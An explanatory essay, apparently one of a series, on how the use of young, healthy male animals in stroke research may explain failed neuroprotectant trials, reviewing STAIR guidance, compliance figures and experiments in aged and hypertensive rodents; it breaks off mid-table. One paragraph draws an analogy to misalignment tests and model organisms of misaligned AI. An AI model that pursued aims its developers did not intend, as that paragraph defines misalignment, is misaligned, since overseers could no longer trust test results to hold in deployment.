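# Young healthy animals, old and ill patients: how far the mismatch explains failed stroke drugs, and what it suggests about tests of AI misalignment

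## Stroke, its animal models, and the question of who is tested

An ischaemic stroke is brain damage caused by a blocked artery. It accounts for 85% of strokes, according to *Comorbidity and age in the modelling of stroke* (McCann and Lawrence, 2020), and most of the rest are bleeds. The blockage is usually in the middle cerebral artery, which supplies much of the outer surface of one half of the brain and some of the deeper structures. A person with this blockage may suddenly lose the use of one side of the body, the ability to speak, or both.

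When one of the brain's large arteries closes, about 1.8 million neurons die every minute, according to *Uncovering the Rosetta Stone* (Bix, Fraser and colleagues, 2018). Cells at the centre of the affected region, where almost no blood arrives, die within minutes, and this dead tissue is the infarct. The tissue around it, the penumbra, still gets a little blood from neighbouring arteries. Neurons stop firing before blood flow falls low enough to kill them, and flow in the penumbra is between those two levels. The penumbra has stopped working and will die if nothing changes, but for a time it can still recover.

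Doctors can try to reopen the artery or to keep the tissue alive while it stays shut. Reopening the artery to restore blood flow (reperfusion) works, and doctors do it either with a clot-dissolving drug such as alteplase or by thrombectomy, in which a specialist threads a device up to the clot and pulls it out. Alteplase works best in the first 4.5 hours, and thrombectomy can help selected patients up to 24 hours after onset. Most patients get neither. *Phased blood-brain barrier disruption in ischaemic stroke* reports that roughly 10–20% of stroke-unit patients receive clot-dissolving drugs and roughly 5–10% receive thrombectomy, with some overlap.

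Reopening the artery also doesn't guarantee recovery. In a pooled analysis that Bix and colleagues cite, only 26.9% of 633 thrombectomy patients had little or no disability after 90 days. Conti, Piccardi and colleagues (2021), in *Translational Stroke Research Review*, describe two men and a woman, aged 70 to 73, who each had a large penumbra on the first scan and a fully reopened artery. One man was living independently three months later. The woman died after her brain swelled. The other man, whose artery had reopened soonest, bled into the damaged tissue and could not walk at three months.

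A neuroprotectant, a drug meant to keep brain tissue alive during a stroke, is therefore appealing. An ambulance crew might give it on the way to hospital, or a specialist alongside a thrombectomy. Laboratories have tested more than 1,000 drugs in animal models of ischaemic stroke, but among those that went on to human trials McCann and Lawrence count only one success, alteplase, which works mainly by reopening the artery. One common explanation is that the animals are young, healthy and mostly male, while the patients are old and ill and about half of them are women. *Beyond Recanalization*, a review from September 2026, still opens its account of the failures with that contrast. The Stroke Therapy Academic Industry Roundtable (STAIR), which recommends how laboratories should test a stroke drug before human trials, has long asked for more varied animals.

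### A typical animal experiment

Suppose a laboratory has twenty male rats of one strain, about three months old and never ill. A surgeon anaesthetises each rat, opens its neck and slides a blunt filament up the internal carotid artery until the tip blocks the entrance to the middle cerebral artery. After, say, ninety minutes, the surgeon pulls the filament back and blood flow returns at once. Leaving it in place would make the blockage permanent. Ten rats, chosen at random, get the drug, and the other ten, the controls, get an inactive solution. A day or two later, someone who does not know which rats got the drug measures the infarct volume, the amount of dead brain tissue, on a scan or on stained slices.

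Now some invented results. The controls have an average infarct of 200 cubic millimetres and the treated rats an average of 140. The drug's effect is the difference as a share of the control value:

(200 − 140) ÷ 200 = 30%

A 30% reduction in infarct size is ordinary in this literature. McCann and Lawrence pooled 1,866 infarct comparisons across many kinds of treatment and found an average reduction of 30.8%.

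The filament method is popular because it leaves plenty of penumbra to save and lets the experimenter decide when blood flow returns. But it involves no clot, and infarct size varies with the size of the filament. Blood flow also returns suddenly, much as it does after a thrombectomy, whereas a clot-dissolving drug restores it gradually. Conti and colleagues describe two common alternatives. Experimenters can apply endothelin-1, which constricts arteries and lets flow return slowly as it wears off, though it is unclear how much penumbra this leaves. Or they can inject a light-sensitive dye and shine a light through the skull, which makes clots form where the light falls, mostly in vessels near the surface.

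Animal studies also measure a different outcome from the one patients care about. They usually measure infarct volume, the amount of dead tissue, after one to three days, while human trials usually score disability at three months. *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?* (van der Worp, Howells and colleagues, 2010) points out that the link between infarct volume and how well a patient functions is moderate at best. A drug could therefore reduce infarct volume in patients as much as it did in rats and still show little benefit on the trial's disability scale.

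### The animal beside the patient

*NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (2007) describes SAINT II, a trial of a neuroprotectant that had done well in animals but did not help patients. The trial enrolled 3,306 people and gave them a 72-hour infusion of either NXY-059 or placebo. Treatment had to begin within six hours of the first symptoms.

In the table below, the figures for patients' age and hypertension come from McCann and Lawrence and cover SAINT II alone. The other patient figures come from *NXY-059 for the Treatment of Acute Stroke* (Diener, Lees and colleagues, 2008), which pooled SAINT II with the smaller SAINT I. The animal percentages come from McCann and Lawrence's tally of 842 studies, and the animal treatment time is a median that van der Worp and colleagues take from a review of five neuroprotectants.

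| | Typical animal | Typical trial patient |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Young adult, a few months old (1.4% of studies used aged animals) | Mean 69 years |
| Sex | Usually male | 55% men |
| Hypertension | No (8.1% of studies used hypertensive animals) | 77% |
| Diabetes | No (1.7% of studies used animals with diabetes or high blood sugar) | 23% |
| Regular medicines | Rarely any | 34% on antiplatelet drugs, 10% on anticoagulants |
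| Time from onset to treatment | Median 10 minutes | Mean 3 hours 47 minutes |

The 842 studies come from 25 systematic reviews of particular treatments, and few date from after 2010, so they are not a random sample of the field. But the sample would have to be very unrepresentative to account for gaps this large.

Some of the mismatches in the table would be easier to fix than others. A laboratory can easily buy female rats, and it could wait four hours before treating the same young rats it uses now. Using old or ill animals is more expensive. The laboratory has to house a rat for many months before it is old, or feed it a special diet until it is obese or diabetic, and more of these animals die after surgery, so the experiment needs more of them. Conti and colleagues also give a scientific reason for using young animals, which is that researchers can study basic mechanisms without the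 confounding effects of ageing. That is a reasonable aim early in a drug's development.

Medication is the least discussed of these differences. Patients with hypertension are often being treated for it, so a rat with untreated high blood pressure still differs from the patients it represents. The medicine may also interact with the trial drug. McCann and Lawrence observe that animal stroke studies involving blood-pressure drugs mostly test them for the acute management of high blood pressure, and seldom give them alongside a candidate neuroprotectant to see whether the two interfere.

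Some differences between rodents and patients would remain even if every laboratory switched to old, hypertensive rats of both sexes. *The dilemma of neuroprotection trials in times of successful endovascular recanalization* (Schmidt-Pogoda, Kaesmacher and colleagues, 2024) compared how infarcts grow in rodents and in people, drawing on 50 rodent studies with repeated brain scans. After a temporary blockage, infarcts in untreated rodents grew by a median of 74% over the next day or two, and neuroprotectants cut this to 23%. In 51 patients whose thrombectomy had succeeded, the median growth was 2%. If these drugs work by preventing late growth, most such patients would have little to gain from them, whatever their age.

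That is an important rival to the explanation from age and illness, but it has limits. The patients came from one hospital and had to be stable enough for a scan on arrival, which probably excluded some of those whose infarcts grew most. (Using the arrival scan as the baseline has the opposite effect, since it includes any growth before the artery opened.) Few of the rodent studies checked that blood had returned to the tissue. The argument also fits current patients better than those in older trials. SAINT I and II recruited between 2003 and 2006, years before the trials that established thrombectomy, and only 39% of their patients received alteplase. Many of their arteries presumably stayed shut for hours, as in patients whose thrombectomy failed. Schmidt-Pogoda and colleagues found median infarct growth of 148% in that group, so there was tissue for a drug to protect.

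### Validity, and what "works less well in the old" means

A study has internal validity if its result is true of the subjects it tested. For the twenty rats, this means that the drug, not a flaw in the experiment, made the treated infarcts smaller. Randomisation prevents one such flaw, in which the surgeon gives the drug to the rats that came through the operation best. It matters even with nearly identical rats because, as van der Worp and colleagues explain, the filament blocks the artery better in some animals than in others. Blinding hides which rats were treated from the person measuring the infarcts, who might otherwise see what they hope to see.

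External validity is whether the result also holds for other subjects and settings, such as older rats, another laboratory or people. Even a flawless experiment can produce a result that is true only of young male rats. But if a benefit came from bias, there is no real effect to carry over to other subjects. *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity* gives the example of unblinded animal stroke studies, which overstated treatment effects by 13% compared with blinded ones. So a failed trial does not by itself show that the rats' age was the problem, because the animal result may have been wrong even for the rats tested.

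Using older animals can make internal validity harder to achieve. More of them die, and those with the largest infarcts die first. Conti and colleagues warn that the survivors of a long experiment are therefore a subgroup with milder strokes.

If the animal result was sound, age and disease can still spoil its transfer to patients, but only through effect modification, which means that a treatment's effect is larger or smaller in one group than in another. People often confuse this with one group simply faring worse, but the two need separate evidence. Older animals and patients do fare worse, but that doesn't establish whether a drug works less well in them. *Neuroinflammation as a Key Driver of Secondary Neurodegeneration Following Stroke?* cites findings that infarcts develop faster in old animals than in young adults, and that the old animals have worse neurological deficits. In the SAINT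 trials, Diener and colleagues found that each extra year of age multiplied the odds of a better outcome by 0.964, or by about 0.69 over ten years.

Suppose a drug reduces infarcts from 100 to 70 cubic millimetres in young rats and from 160 to 112 in old rats. The old rats have much larger strokes, and even with the drug they end up with more dead tissue than untreated young rats. But the drug reduces infarct volume by 30% in both groups, so a laboratory that tested only young rats would get the right percentage for old ones. If the drug instead reduced the old rats' infarcts only to 152, a 5% reduction, the laboratory's estimate would be badly wrong.

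Whether a drug's effect differs with age can depend on the scale used to measure it. In the equal-proportion case, the drug saves 30 cubic millimetres in a young rat and 48 in an old one, so it works better in the old rat when measured by volume. Animal stroke studies mostly compare percentages, which makes proportion the natural scale for them, but a claim about effect modification is incomplete without a stated scale.

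Hypertension alone could explain a trial that found no benefit only if it removed nearly all of the drug's effect. Suppose a drug shrinks infarcts by 30% in people with normal blood pressure and does nothing in people with hypertension. In SAINT II, 77% of patients were hypertensive. With that mix, and strokes of similar size in both groups, the average reduction would be 0.23 × 30%, or about 7%, which a trial could easily miss. If the drug worked half as well in hypertensive patients, the average would be about 18%, which would be much harder to miss, even allowing for the loose link between infarct volume and disability.

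People who test AI systems have a similar problem. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. A misalignment test puts the system in a situation, often an artificial one, and records whether it shows misalignment. A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is an AI model to which researchers have given a misaligned trait so that they can study the trait and try out remedies. In both cases, researchers get a result in a setting that is easy to arrange and have to ask whether it would hold in deployment, where the system's work has real users and consequences.

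## What the STAIR recommendations ask for, and how often they were followed

STAIR began in 1999 as a meeting of academic stroke researchers and drug companies. Its participants published recommendations on animal testing that year and updated them in 2009 and 2021. Haupt, Gerner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quest for Quality in Translational Stroke Research* that the recommendations are not binding and that many laboratories still do not take full account of them.

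### What changed between 1999 and 2021

The 1999 recommendations were mostly meant to establish that a drug's effect was real and that doctors could give the drug in time. *RIGOR Guidelines* (Lapchak, Zhang and Noble-Haeusslein, 2012) lists the main items. Researchers were to randomise and blind their studies, show a benefit in at least two laboratories and in a second species, and consider sex differences, the dose and the route by which the drug enters the body. They were also to measure infarct volume and how well the animal functioned, in the first three days and again between one and four weeks. Haupt and colleagues add that researchers were to test drugs on permanent blockages before temporary ones, and in rodents before species with folded brains.

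The 1999 recommendations advised laboratories to look for a "clinically useful therapeutic window". The window is the period after the stroke begins during which the drug still works. To find it, a laboratory treats separate groups of animals at, say, one, two, four and six hours and sees when the benefit disappears. Defining a window is a weaker requirement than treating animals as late as patients are treated. A laboratory that found its drug useless after thirty minutes would have defined the window, even though one that short would not be clinically useful.

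Lapchak and colleagues' list does not include age or other diseases. McCullough's lecture slides, *The Future of STAIRS*, give nearly the same list, which also omits both, and add "still not good" beside the item on the time window. Both lists are summaries, and the second follows the first so closely that it is hardly independent confirmation. The 1999 participants may have mentioned older animals somewhere in their text, but if they did, later readers did not treat it as a main recommendation.

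*Update of the stroke therapy academic industry roundtable preclinical recommendations* (2009) changed that. It advised researchers to begin with young, healthy males, then test the drug in females, in aged animals, and in animals with conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and high cholesterol. People who blame failed trials on young male rats sometimes wrongly cite STAIR as having told laboratories to stop using them. The advice on timing changed little, with more stress on repeatable results in several species.

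The 2021 revision came from a workshop at the eleventh STAIR conference, where participants divided animal testing into an exploratory "qualification" phase and a definitive "validation" phase. They said researchers should work out how any new drug acts, how the body handles it, and whether it enters the brain from the blood and reaches its target there. Before human trials, researchers "could" then test the drug in animals of both sexes and different ages, and in animals with other diseases, perhaps in a trial shared among several laboratories.

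"Could" is weaker than the "should" of 2009, and the change looks deliberate. Lyden (2021), the first author of the workshop's report, also uses "could" for the same advice in *Cerebroprotection for Acute Ischemic Stroke*. A parallel group that advises on stem-cell treatments for stroke was just as tentative. According to Lapchak and colleagues, its second report raised only the "possible addition" of hypertensive or diabetic animals.

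The 2021 participants also rethought timing. Neurons, the cells that support them and the cells that line blood vessels die at different speeds, so the right time to give a drug depends on which cells it is meant to protect. The workshop called this the target window. Lyden suggests, for example, that a drug for neurons would have to be given very early, while a drug for damaged blood vessels might be more useful hours or days later. If that is right, no single delay before treatment would make every animal experiment realistic.

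| | 1999 | 2009 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Not in the summary lists | Aged animals, after young ones | Include age before human trials |
| Other diseases | Not in the summary lists | Hypertension, diabetes, high cholesterol and similar, after healthy animals | Include other diseases before human trials |
| Sex | Consider sex differences | Females, after males | Both sexes |
| Timing | Look for a clinically useful time window | Define the window repeatably, in several species | Fit the timing to the cells the drug targets |

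*Updated Priorities for Cerebroprotection Trials* (2026), from STAIR's thirteenth meeting, is about the design of trials in patients, including which outcomes they should measure.

### Why young, healthy males come first

The 2009 order makes most sense as a filter, since most candidates will fail and a cheap test can rule many of them out early. Suppose a laboratory has twenty candidate drugs, a test in young rats costs one unit of money, a test in old hypertensive rats costs five, and a quarter of the drugs pass the first test. Running both tests on every drug would cost 120 units. Running the cheap test on all twenty and the expensive one only on the five that passed would cost 20 + 25, or 45 units.

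The order also makes a failure easier to interpret. If a laboratory first tests a drug in old, diabetic rats and the drug does nothing, the dose may have been wrong, the drug may not work in any animal, or age or diabetes may have blocked its effect. A laboratory that has already seen the same dose work in young, healthy rats can rule out some of these explanations.

The filter also discards any drug that works only in old or ill animals. It's hard to know how many such drugs exist, because laboratories that test in this order would never find them. They are plausible, though, since McCann and Lawrence cite evidence that certain treatments help diabetic animals more than healthy ones.

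Lapchak and colleagues doubted that the later steps would help as much as STAIR hoped. In two alteplase trials they describe, between 62% and 66% of patients had hypertension and between 15% and 24% had diabetes. Most of these patients were taking medicines for their conditions, whereas hypertensive rats usually are not. They also noted that diabetic patients respond badly to alteplase, and asked whether developers should first establish a benefit in older people of both sexes and leave tests in diabetic patients until after the drug was on the market.

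No laboratory could test every kind of patient. With five conditions, each present or absent, there are 32 combinations, or 64 counting both sexes. McCann and Lawrence suggest concentrating on the most common conditions, such as old age and hypertension. They also warn against confusing a brief rise in blood pressure or blood sugar with a long-standing disease. A rat injected with sugar before surgery has high blood sugar, but not the changes in blood vessels and immune system that come with years of diabetes.

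### Why nobody can yet validate the advice

The 2009 update says that researchers had accepted the 1999 recommendations as reasonable but had neither followed them closely nor rigorously validated them. It says the new version could not be validated either until a treatment developed along these lines succeeded in patients, and it expresses only the hope that following the advice would improve the odds of success.

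Checking a test requires both drugs that work and drugs that don't. Suppose a laboratory gives old, hypertensive rats ten neuroprotectants that failed in patients, and all ten fail again. This could happen because the rats were so frail that no drug could help them, so it wouldn't show that the advice to use such rats was sound, even though following it would have prevented ten useless trials. To rule out that explanation, the laboratory would need to see whether a neuroprotectant known to work in patients also works in the rats. Alteplase is a poor substitute because it works mainly by reopening the artery.

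"Cannot be validated" is therefore right about full validation, but a little too strong if it means that nothing can be learned in the meantime. If the ten failed drugs had succeeded in the old, hypertensive rats, that would be strong evidence against the idea that age and hypertension explain their failure in patients. The STAIR participants of 2021 were no more confident than their predecessors. They wrote that, without a proven neuroprotectant as a standard, it remained speculative whether fuller animal testing could predict results in patients.

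The drug failures since 1999 don't refute the STAIR recommendations either, at least where laboratories ignored them. The more often laboratories followed the recommendations, the more the failures count against that advice.

### How often laboratories used old or ill animals

Of the 842 animal studies that McCann and Lawrence tallied, 96 (11.4%) tested a treatment in animals that were aged or had another disease. Most of the 96 used hypertensive animals, and only 12 used aged ones. When McCann and Lawrence plotted the studies by publication year, they saw no sign that the number with aged or ill animals was rising.

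They read this as a continuing failure to consider the health of stroke patients. The figures support that reading for past practice, but they are weaker evidence about whether laboratories followed the 2009 advice. The sample is not random, and few of its studies date from 2010 or later, so most of the laboratories could not have read the update before they began.

The 11.4% figure is also a poor measure of compliance because the 2009 advice applies to the whole series of tests a drug goes through, and most early tests are supposed to use young, healthy males. If every drug had nine such studies and then one good study in old, hypertensive animals of both sexes, only 10% of studies would include old or ill animals, yet every drug would have had some of the testing STAIR recommended.

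Counting by treatment makes the record look better, though there were often few results from aged or ill animals. Of the 25 systematic reviews, most of which covered one treatment or one type of treatment, 22 contained at least one such result. But the whole collection had only 12 studies of aged animals, so at least 13 of the reviews had none, unless the same study appeared in more than one review. For most types of treatment, McCann and Lawrence also found too few data to tell whether the treatment worked in aged or ill animals. Laboratories had tried NXY-059, for example, in hypertensive animals before the SAINT trials, but never in aged animals or in animals with any other disease.

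Research on brain haemorrhage, the kind of stroke caused by a bleed, has a similar record. *Translational Intracerebral Hemorrhage Research* surveyed 281 animal studies of neuroprotectants. Among the 270 that stated the animals' sex, about 96% used male rats and about 3% used females. Only 16 of the 281 used aged or ill animals: nine used aged rats, four used rats with high blood sugar, and just three used hypertensive rats, although hypertension is a leading cause of brain haemorrhage. The survey counted any rat over a year old as aged, though a rat of that age is closer to middle-aged. STAIR's advice is about ischaemic stroke, so it wasn't addressed to these laboratories, but they faced much the same choice of animals.

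Newer reviews of single treatments give no hint of a change:

- *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Therapeutic Hypothermia and Pharmacological Cotherapies* covers animal studies that combined cooling with a drug. In 84% of them the animals were male, and the rest did not state the sex. One study used hypertensive animals, none used animals with any other disease, and apparently none used aged ones.
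- *Preclinical systematic review of CCR5 antagonists* covers a class of drugs that block a receptor on immune and brain cells. It found only five studies. All used male animals, and none used animals with hypertension, diabetes or another relevant disease.
- *Tanshinone IIA and sodium tanshinone IIA sulfonate in ischemic stroke*, on a compound from a Chinese medicinal plant, gives no count. Its authors report that most studies use young adult male rodents without the diseases common in patients.

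These reviews are too small and specialised to give a rate for the whole field, but they make it unlikely that testing in old and ill animals had become routine by the time these studies were done.

Poor reporting makes all such counts less certain. Only 47% of the haemorrhage studies gave the animals' age, and more than half of the cooling studies did not. Some of the animals whose age wasn't given could have been old, but this probably doesn't change the counts much, since a laboratory that went to the trouble of using old rats would have had good reason to mention it.

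### Why laboratories kept using young males

Patrick Lyden, who also led the 2021 workshop report, says in Clinical Research News' *Multi-Lab Preclinical Model Aims To Solve The Reproducibility Crisis* (2023) that scientists have long agreed on what the animals should be like. He says they keep "doing it wrong" because they want to finish experiments and publish them quickly and cheaply.

The extra expense and difficulty of using old and ill animals is a large part of this. Animals take a long time to age or fall ill, and McCann and Lawrence mention that laboratories may have to buy them from specialised suppliers and that the experiments are more difficult. The death rate can also be high. *Technical Feasibility and Protocol Compliance in the Second Stroke Pre-Clinical Assessment Network*, by Lyden, Johnson and colleagues, reports on a recent trial in rodents across several laboratories.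 After treatment, 21% of all the animals and 40% of the aged mice died. The rate among aged mice was still lower than in the network's earlier trial.

A rough calculation shows how this adds up. For a comparison of two groups, a standard rule of thumb gives the number of animals needed in each:

n ≈ 16 × (s ÷ d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of infarct size, which measures how much it varies from one animal to the next, and d is the difference the laboratory hopes to detect. With this many animals, the experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Suppose that s and d are both 30% of the average infarct size in young control rats. The laboratory then needs 16 survivors per group, and if 10% die, it must operate on about 18 per group.

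Old rats tend to vary more. If s rises to 40%, the laboratory needs about 28 survivors per group, and if 40% die it must operate on about 47. That is more than two and a half times as many animals, each of which someone has had to feed and house for a year or more. (The 40% death rate comes from mice, and fewer animals would die in an experiment that ended after a day or two.)

With those 47 rats per group, a laboratory could test only whether the drug works in old rats. Showing that it works less well in old rats than in young ones would take far more animals. If the true reductions were 30% in the young and 15% in the old, the laboratory would need about 125 survivors in each of four groups, even if the old rats varied no more than the young. Few single laboratories could afford an experiment with 500 rats.

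Career incentives also discourage researchers from testing drugs in old or ill animals. McCann and Lawrence note that universities and funders mainly reward novelty and impact when they hire, promote and award grants. A researcher who spends two years testing whether someone else's drug still works in old, hypertensive rats may get one unexciting paper from it, while a colleague who uses young rats can publish several in that time. The high cost of such work also makes it harder to fund.

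None of this explains the shortage of females, since a young female rat costs about as much as a young male. Researchers have commonly justified it by saying that hormone cycles would make results from females more variable. McCullough argues for more balance, and points out that since 1993 US law has required clinical research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to include women. The NIH's policy of balancing the sexes in cell and animal studies came much later.

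Laboratories did improve in some ways that STAIR had asked for. McCann and Lawrence say that the reported quality of stroke experiments, which includes randomisation and blinding, has risen since the first STAIR meeting. Lapchak and colleagues proposed a checklist for authors submitting to the journal *Translational Stroke Research*, with seven yes-or-no items that included randomisation and blinding. None was about age, sex or disease, though one covered whether the authors had justified their choice of model. Laboratories seem to have taken up the parts of the advice that were easy to follow and that an editor might ask about.

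Many of them also had a fair defence, since a researcher who wants to know whether blocking a certain enzyme protects neurons doesn't need old, diabetic rats to find out. McCann and Lawrence accept this for exploratory research, and demand such animals only in the confirmatory studies that inform a decision to test a drug in patients. The 2021 division into two phases is based on much the same distinction.

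This defence covers most individual papers, but not a decision to start a human trial on the strength of those papers alone. Often no one is responsible for the confirmatory work in between. The academic laboratory already has its publication, and the next study is expensive and unoriginal. McCann and Lawrence's preferred remedy is to share confirmatory trials among several laboratories, so that no single group has to pay for all the old and ill animals.

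They also raise the option of matching patients to the animals. If a drug has only worked in animals with normal blood pressure, its first trials could enrol only patients with normal blood pressure. That would be more rigorous, but it would have ruled out 77% of the participants in SAINT II. An age limit of 65 would exclude about three-quarters of strokes. A company that enrolled only patients similar to young, healthy rats would struggle to fill its trial, and a successful trial would show that the drug worked in only a small minority of stroke patients.

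## Single-laboratory experiments: how age, disease and sex change a stroke and a drug's effect

Many laboratories have compared strokes in young and old animals, but most of these experiments did not test a drug, so they show only whether age makes a stroke worse. To find out whether age changes a drug's effect, a laboratory needs at least four groups: young and old animals, each with and without the drug.

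Even an experiment with four groups can mislead if the researchers analyse young and old animals separately. Suppose a drug shrinks infarcts by 30% in young rats, give or take 24 percentage points, and by 20% in old rats, with the same margin. The result is statistically significant in young rats, where the range of 6% to 54% excludes zero, but not in old rats, where the range of −4% to 44% includes it. The difference between the two effects is 10 points, give or take 34, so the experiment gives little reason to think that age matters. Researchers who looked only at whether each result was significant could conclude, without good evidence, that the drug works only in the young.

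### Age

Collaterals, small arteries that link the territories of neighbouring large ones, carry the blood that keeps the penumbra alive. In mice, they become fewer and narrower from about 16 months, which *Mouse models of Alzheimer's disease cause rarefaction of pial collaterals* equates to about 52 human years. *The Implications of Aging on Vascular Health* cites a finding that old mice had six times the resistance to flow through their collaterals and infarcts three times as severe. Rats seem to be similar, as *Impaired Collateral Flow in Pial Arterioles of Aged Rats During Ischemic Stroke* reports more early damage in 11 aged rats than in 11 young ones.

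Poor collaterals could weaken a drug's effect by carrying less blood, and so less of the drug, to the penumbra. The penumbra may also die sooner, which leaves less tissue to save when the drug arrives.

The immune response also changes with age. In *Aging exacerbates neutrophil pathogenicity in ischemic stroke*, researchers blocked an artery for 60 minutes in mice aged 3 and 22 months. Within a week, 60% of the old mice and none of the young mice had died. The researchers attribute this partly to neutrophils, white blood cells that arrive early at an injury. Yet at 24 hours the old mice had smaller infarcts than the young ones. *Targeting PD‐L1 for Ischemic Stroke Recovery* (Hang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the same combination of smaller infarcts and worse disability in 18-month-old mice, though it cites other studies in which old mice had larger infarcts.

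One possible reason is that the old mice with the largest infarcts had already died. Hoda, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Sex-independent neuroprotection with minocycline after experimental thromboembolic stroke*, injected a clot into an artery supplying the brain. A day later, 10 of 17 untreated old male mice had died, against 3 of 17 younger adults. The average infarct filled 34.6% of the affected half of the brain in the old survivors and 43.1% in the younger ones. If every mouse that died had an infarct filling 50%, the averages for all 17 mice in each group would be 43.7% in the old and 44.3% in the younger, and the gap would almost disappear.

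That may not be the whole explanation. The old males also regained more blood flow without treatment (41% of normal after six hours, against 24%), which would have limited the damage. In the 22-month-old mice, the 60% death rate covers a week, so it is less relevant to infarcts measured after one day unless many of the mice died early. Either way, infarct volume is a poor measure of how ill an old animal is.

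Minocycline, an antibiotic that also reduces inflammation, worked about as well in old mice as in younger ones. Hoda and colleagues injected 6 mg/kg into a vein immediately after the clot lodged. The average infarct fell from 43.1% to 18.8% in adult males of about 24 weeks, a reduction of 56%, and from 34.6% to 16.8% in males of about 18 months, a reduction of 51%. Among old mice of both sexes, 21 of 40 untreated animals died, compared with 6 of 24 treated ones. But only seven old males survived in each group, and no patient is treated that soon after a stroke begins.

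Hang and colleagues got a different result with an antibody against PD-L1, a protein that restrains immune cells. They blocked an artery for 45 minutes in male mice aged 8–10 weeks or 18 months, and injected 50 micrograms of antibody one hour and 24 hours after blood flow returned. With six mice per group for infarcts and eight for movement tests, the drug shrank infarcts by a larger proportion in the young mice, which also recovered better. The researchers compared the two reductions directly, which many such studies don't do. The stroke had raised PD-L1 less in the old mice, which plausibly explains the difference because the antibody had less to act on. However, every mouse got the same dose, and old mice are usually heavier, so they probably got less of the drug for their weight.

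The most worrying case is apocynin, which blocks enzymes that produce harmful oxygen compounds. In an experiment described in *Role of NADPH Oxidases in Stroke Recovery*, researchers gave it to rats 30 minutes before injecting a clot, then gave a clot-dissolving drug two hours after the clot. Apocynin reduced infarct volume in rats aged 3–4 months but increased it in rats aged 18–20 months. It reduced leakage through the blood–brain barrier, the vessel lining that keeps much of the blood's contents out of the brain, but only in the young rats. Giving a drug before a stroke is a poor test of treatment, but a laboratory that had used only young rats would have wrongly expected apocynin to reduce infarct volume in older ones too.

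*Insulin-Like Growth Factor-1 Is Neuroprotective in Aged Rats With Ischemic Stroke* describes apocynin more mildly, as a drug whose benefit was absent in aged rats. It describes the antidepressant fluoxetine the same way. But the fluoxetine results in adult and aged rats come from separate papers, so some other difference between the experiments could explain the contrast.

Old and young animals can also respond equally well for different reasons. In *Different immunological mechanisms govern protection from experimental stroke*, an experimental immune treatment called RTL1000 reduced infarcts to a similar extent in mice aged 8 weeks and 16 months. It kept white blood cells out of the brain in the old mice, while in the young mice it reduced cell death and altered immune cells in the spleen. (Two of the researchers had a financial interest in a company that might profit from the treatment.)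 A change in an old animal's biology is therefore weak evidence that a drug will fail in old animals.

These experiments show that ageing can remove a treatment's benefit. *Calorie restriction and stroke* gives another example, in which intermittent fasting before the stroke protected young mice strongly, middle-aged mice less and old mice not at all. But we can't use these experiments to estimate how often ageing removes a benefit, because laboratories choose which treatments to retest in old animals and which results to publish.

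### Hypertension

Hypertension also reduces the number and width of collaterals, according to *Collateral Vessels Have Unique Endothelial and Smooth Muscle Cell Phenotypes*. In *Spontaneously hypertensive rats display reduced microglial activation in response to ischemic stroke*, De Geyter, Stoop and colleagues (2012) tested whether hypertension makes a stroke worse. They used endothelin-1 to cause strokes in conscious male rats from two related strains, one bred to develop high blood pressure and one with normal pressure.

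After 24 hours the hypertensive rats had larger infarcts and worse disability. By 72 hours both differences had disappeared, although few rats remained in the experiment by then. The measured effect of hypertension therefore depended on when the researchers looked. Blood flow had fallen no further in the hypertensive rats than in the others, so their brains seemed to tolerate the same loss of blood less well. At 24 hours they also had about half as many activated microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, in one of the damaged regions. A drug that works by calming microglia might therefore have less effect in these animals, but the experiment did not test such a drug.

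Some of the gap between the strains may exist because the comparison rats, which had normal blood pressure, were unusually hard to injure. A dose of 120 picomoles of endothelin-1 produces an infarct in ordinary Wistar rats, but it produced none in the comparison rats, which needed 180. De Geyter and colleagues partly answer this concern by citing evidence that the hypertensive strain gets larger infarcts only once its blood pressure has risen, which suggests that the pressure matters and not just the strain's other genes.

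The same research group tested insulin-like growth factor-1 (IGF-1), a protein that helps cells grow and survive, in healthy young, aged and hypertensive rats. It reduced infarct volume by 32% in healthy three-month-old rats and also protected aged rats, but it worked less well in hypertensive ones. "Old and ill" is therefore too broad a category for predicting whether a drug will work. If these results are right, a laboratory that added old rats to its tests but not hypertensive ones would have missed the drug's weaker effect in hypertensive animals.

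### Diabetes and obesity

Obese rodents have more brain damage and a leakier blood–brain barrier after a stroke than lean ones, and McCann and Lawrence cite evidence that brain cells also die much faster in obese rodents. Faster cell death could easily be mistaken for resistance to a drug. Suppose a drug works when given up to four hours after a stroke in lean mice, but only up to two hours after in obese mice. A laboratory that treated both at three hours would conclude that the drug does not work in obese mice, when they only needed it sooner. To discover this, it would have to treat obese mice at several delays.

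Diabetes seems to greatly change the brain's early response to a stroke. *Influence of sex, age and diabetes on brain transcriptome and proteome modifications* (Ramiro, Faura and colleagues, 2023) compared gene activity in the damaged and undamaged sides of mouse brains two hours after a stroke began. Activity differed between the two sides for 61 genes in young males, 77 in young females, 24 in old males and 699 in young diabetic males.

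These counts make the groups look more different than they are. The diabetic mice came from a different strain, and the researchers analysed each group separately, with six to eight stroke animals in each. A gene was counted only if it passed a statistical threshold, so a group of very similar animals would have a higher count even if the stroke had affected them no more than the others. All four groups also shared some of the most strongly altered genes. None of the mice got a drug, so the result only suggests where a drug's effect might differ.

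Tests of exendin-4, a diabetes medicine, give more direct evidence. *Exendin-4 Reduces Ischemic Brain Injury* reports an experiment in which obese, diabetic 14-month-old mice received 50 micrograms per kilogram either 1.5 or 3 hours after a stroke, then a much smaller daily dose for a week. The drug protected neurons at both delays, as it had in healthy two-month-old mice. But in the older mice it did so only in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and not in the deeper striatum. The older mice differed from the healthy ones in age, weight and blood sugar, so the experiment cannot show which difference was responsible.

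### Fingolimod in three kinds of mice

Fingolimod, a multiple sclerosis drug, keeps certain white blood cells out of the brain by trapping them in the lymph nodes. Diaz Diaz, Malone and colleagues (2022), in *Preclinical Evaluation of Fingolimod in Rodent Models of Stroke*, tested it in young mice, aged mice, and mice whose genetic defect and fatty diet gave them high cholesterol and clogged arteries. All the mice were male. The researchers permanently sealed a branch of the middle cerebral artery and gave 0.5 mg/kg of fingolimod or salt water after 2, 24 and 48 hours. They assigned treatments at random and stayed blind to them until they had finished the analysis.

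| | Young mice | Aged mice | Mice with high blood fats |
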